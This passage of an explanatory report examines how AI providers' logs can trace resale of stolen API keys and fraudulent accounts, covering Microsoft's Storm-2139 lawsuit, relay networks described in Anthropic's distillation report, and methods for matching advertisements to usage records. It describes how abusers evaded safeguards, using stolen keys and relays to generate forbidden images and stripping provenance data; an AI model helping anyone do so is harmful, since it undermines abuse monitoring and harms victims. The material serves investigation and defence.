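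The Hansa team shared its crawls through IMPACT, a US government portal for cybersecurity data. Christin (2022), in *Measuring and Analyzing Online Anonymous ('Darknet') Marketplaces*, describes how Carnegie Mellon University had already shared data on 12 other markets there, with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. The project served 69 requests from 25 institutions in six countries over two contracts. Anyone could browse an anonymised version on a separate website, but researchers who wanted the full data had to sign an agreement with the university. IMPACT accepted only users from legitimate organisations in places the Department had approved.

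Christin's second contract ended in September 2021. The Hansa team was still directing researchers to IMPACT in 2022, but it is unclear whether the portal still takes requests. Cambridge also depends on temporary money, now mainly a European research grant, and Pankow and colleagues recommend securing long-term funding.

A further condition in the appendix is that researchers who use the Hansa crawls should never try to provide legal proof of criminal conduct. A police officer who found a seller of AI accounts in a dataset shared on such terms would have to build the case from other evidence.

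### What an AI company can see

A stolen API key works only if the buyer's requests reach the AI company, so the company can observe the key in use, whereas drug producers do not learn when a customer takes a pill. The company's logs can show which account or key sent a request, when, from which internet address and to which model. The address gives a rough location. Payment records may show that someone used one card to open 50 trial accounts. If the company stores prompts, its staff may also be able to see what the user wanted.

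These records are temporary, and few employees can read them. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the rules for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, but keeps none for customers it has allowed to switch off abuse monitoring. Reviewers can open only the exchanges that an automated system has flagged, and need a manager's approval each time. If an archivist reports an advertisement on 10 April, Microsoft will already have deleted any prompts sent before 11 March.

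A provider's logs do not normally show who sold the access or what it cost. If buyers connect through a relay, the logs may not show who they are either, because all requests come from the relay's server. A hundred customers then look like one heavy user. If the relay has substituted a cheaper model, some of their requests will never reach the provider.

When someone runs an open-weight or stolen model on their own computer, the developer has no record of its use. Developers' logs are therefore most useful for investigating stolen and farmed accounts, and don't help with a criminal chatbot built on a downloaded model.

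### From a stolen key to four defendants

In July 2024 Microsoft's AI incident team noticed, through the company's own monitoring, that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft says the team cancelled the key and then saw more stolen keys appear on an anonymous message board. The company named the group behind the thefts Storm-2139.

According to the complaint, the group supplied software that gave users a simple page for requesting images, and a relay that sent the requests to Microsoft with stolen keys. The relay also logged the prompts and saved the images on a computer in Virginia. Microsoft's service had attached hidden data to each image identifying the service as the source. The group's software could remove this data, but enough of it survived to help investigators trace many of the images. Microsoft said in the complaint that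 it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024), and a judge let it seize a website that the group relied on. Steven Masada, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit, announced the seizure in January 2025. He wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that it would help Microsoft identify the operators and find out how they made money. Microsoft's later statements do not list what it found on the site.

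AI companies' records reveal more about what happened once the lawsuit became public. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces posts from channels the company was watching, where people guessed at the defendants' identities. In one post, someone claimed that a member called "Fiz" had leaked a real first name on two programming sites. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. In one email, the sender blamed "Drago", and another email described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Other people posted the lawyers' personal details.

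In its amended complaint of 27 February 2025, Microsoft named four people who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

The posts and emails were useful leads but would be weak evidence by themselves. The emails' senders had an obvious reason to shift the blame. The LinkedIn profile for "Fiz" had no posts or followers and listed a course of study from 2006 to 2026, and anyone could have made it. A court might treat it much like the VK page in *Vayner*, where an appeals court ruled that the defendant's details on the page were not enough to attribute it to him. Microsoft probably had better evidence, but it says in the complaint only that it identified "Fiz" through investigation and discovery.

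The number of users is also uncertain. The complaint lists seven, three of whom did not seem to have made forbidden images, while Microsoft's account in May 2025 mentions ten. If the anonymous email was right about 3,500 users and described the same relay, the complaint lists only 0.2 per cent of them.

No court is known to have tested this evidence at a trial. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases updated in 2026, reports the seizure but no judgment or arrests, although it mentions arrests and prison sentences in other cases. Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its filings to stop them spreading. This protects the victims, but readers of the complaint cannot check the company's description against the original material.

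### What the companies report

This was Microsoft's first lawsuit over harmful AI content. AI companies describe the resale of access more often in misuse reports than in lawsuits. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) explains how Chinese AI laboratories reached Claude through commercial relays. One relay network controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.

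A crawler could not have counted those accounts, because a relay's customers see only its web address and price list. The logs also show that the Chinese company MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. However, researchers cannot infer the number of customers from the 20,000 accounts, because a relay may need hundreds of accounts to serve one laboratory but only a few to serve many hobbyists.

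According to TechAfrica News (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as an independent AI, relied on commercial models, and that exposed API keys were supplying a black market. Google disabled accounts in response. The May edition drew on data from Google's Gemini models and on investigations of break-ins at other companies. A summary reposted by traeai describes software that automatically registers accounts to exploit free trials.

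Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions stolen API keys in the case of a hacktivist who attacked several victims. The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report sorts cases into seven kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, fraud and illicit distillation. Resale is not one of them, so the case of someone who bought a stolen account for ordinary programming would not clearly fit any of the categories.

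OpenAI also publishes reports on accounts it has banned for misuse. All such reports include only cases that the company detected and chose to describe, so an increase in reported stolen keys may reflect more thefts or better detection.

### Matching an advertisement to a log

An archive may contain the seller's name and price, and an AI provider may have the record of use. Connecting the two would reveal much more than either source does alone.

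Some advertisements contain enough detail to start a search. The operator of a service called Poison Claude offered four named Claude models and explained that the service ran on Amazon's $100 sign-up credits, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). An investigator could look for groups of new accounts that spend only this credit, and only on those models, but Amazon would have to run the search because the accounts are with Amazon, not Anthropic. The operator could also see every customer's prompts. If police seized the operator's server, its records might connect buyers to the accounts they had used.

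Part of a key is far better evidence than a date. Suppose that a provider has a million active keys and that, on any day, one in 10,000 of them suddenly receives requests from a new country. An advertisement for keys stolen "last week" would then fit about 700 keys. But if the seller's screenshot shows the last four characters of a key, and keys consist of random digits and upper- and lower-case letters, the expected number of other keys with the same ending is

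1,000,000 ÷ 62⁴ ≈ 0.07.

The four characters would therefore probably identify one key. A screenshot of a conversation could work just as well if the provider still had the prompt and could search for its exact words. A lawful test purchase gives the most direct match. The tester sends a random sentence through the purchased access, and the provider looks up which account sent it.

A match could also help to measure sales. In the invented advertisement for 40 keys at $300 each, the archived page shows the price but not how many keys the seller sold. If the provider found that 12 of those keys began to receive requests from unfamiliar addresses in the following fortnight, the seller might have earned about

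12 × $300 = $3,600.

Forum threads alone would not have been enough to make this estimate, but it is still rough because the thief may have used some of the keys personally or sold the same key twice.

Privacy is one obstacle to such work. The log of a stolen key mixes the thief's prompts with the real customer's, so an outsider who read it might see the customer's private business. An archive's academic licence may also forbid researchers to identify individual sellers. Exchanging only hashes of keys would reduce both problems.

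Companies also want to keep their detection methods secret. If a provider announced that it had caught a relay because its accounts all paid with similar cards, other relay operators would stop using similar cards. Outsiders therefore tend to learn how many accounts a company banned, but not why it thought they were connected.

Commercial interests can distort what AI companies report. A provider may prefer not to reveal thefts that make its security look poor, and may be more willing to publish cases that support its policies or reflect badly on competitors. Anthropic's report on distillation, for example, accuses rival developers. Its figures may be correct, but nobody outside the company can examine the logs to confirm them.

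An archivist could test a provider's matching without seeing its logs, for example by sending it the hashes of ten advertised keys mixed with the hashes of ten invented ones. If the provider reports a match for an invented key, its method is faulty. To check whether the provider is hiding genuine matches, the archivist could add hashes of keys that their owners have confirmed were stolen.

A provider could also let researchers work on its premises and publish only totals, as the Dutch police did with Hansa. The researchers could then check how the provider groups accounts and counts thefts. Readers would still have to trust the researchers, but they would no longer rely entirely on what the provider reports.
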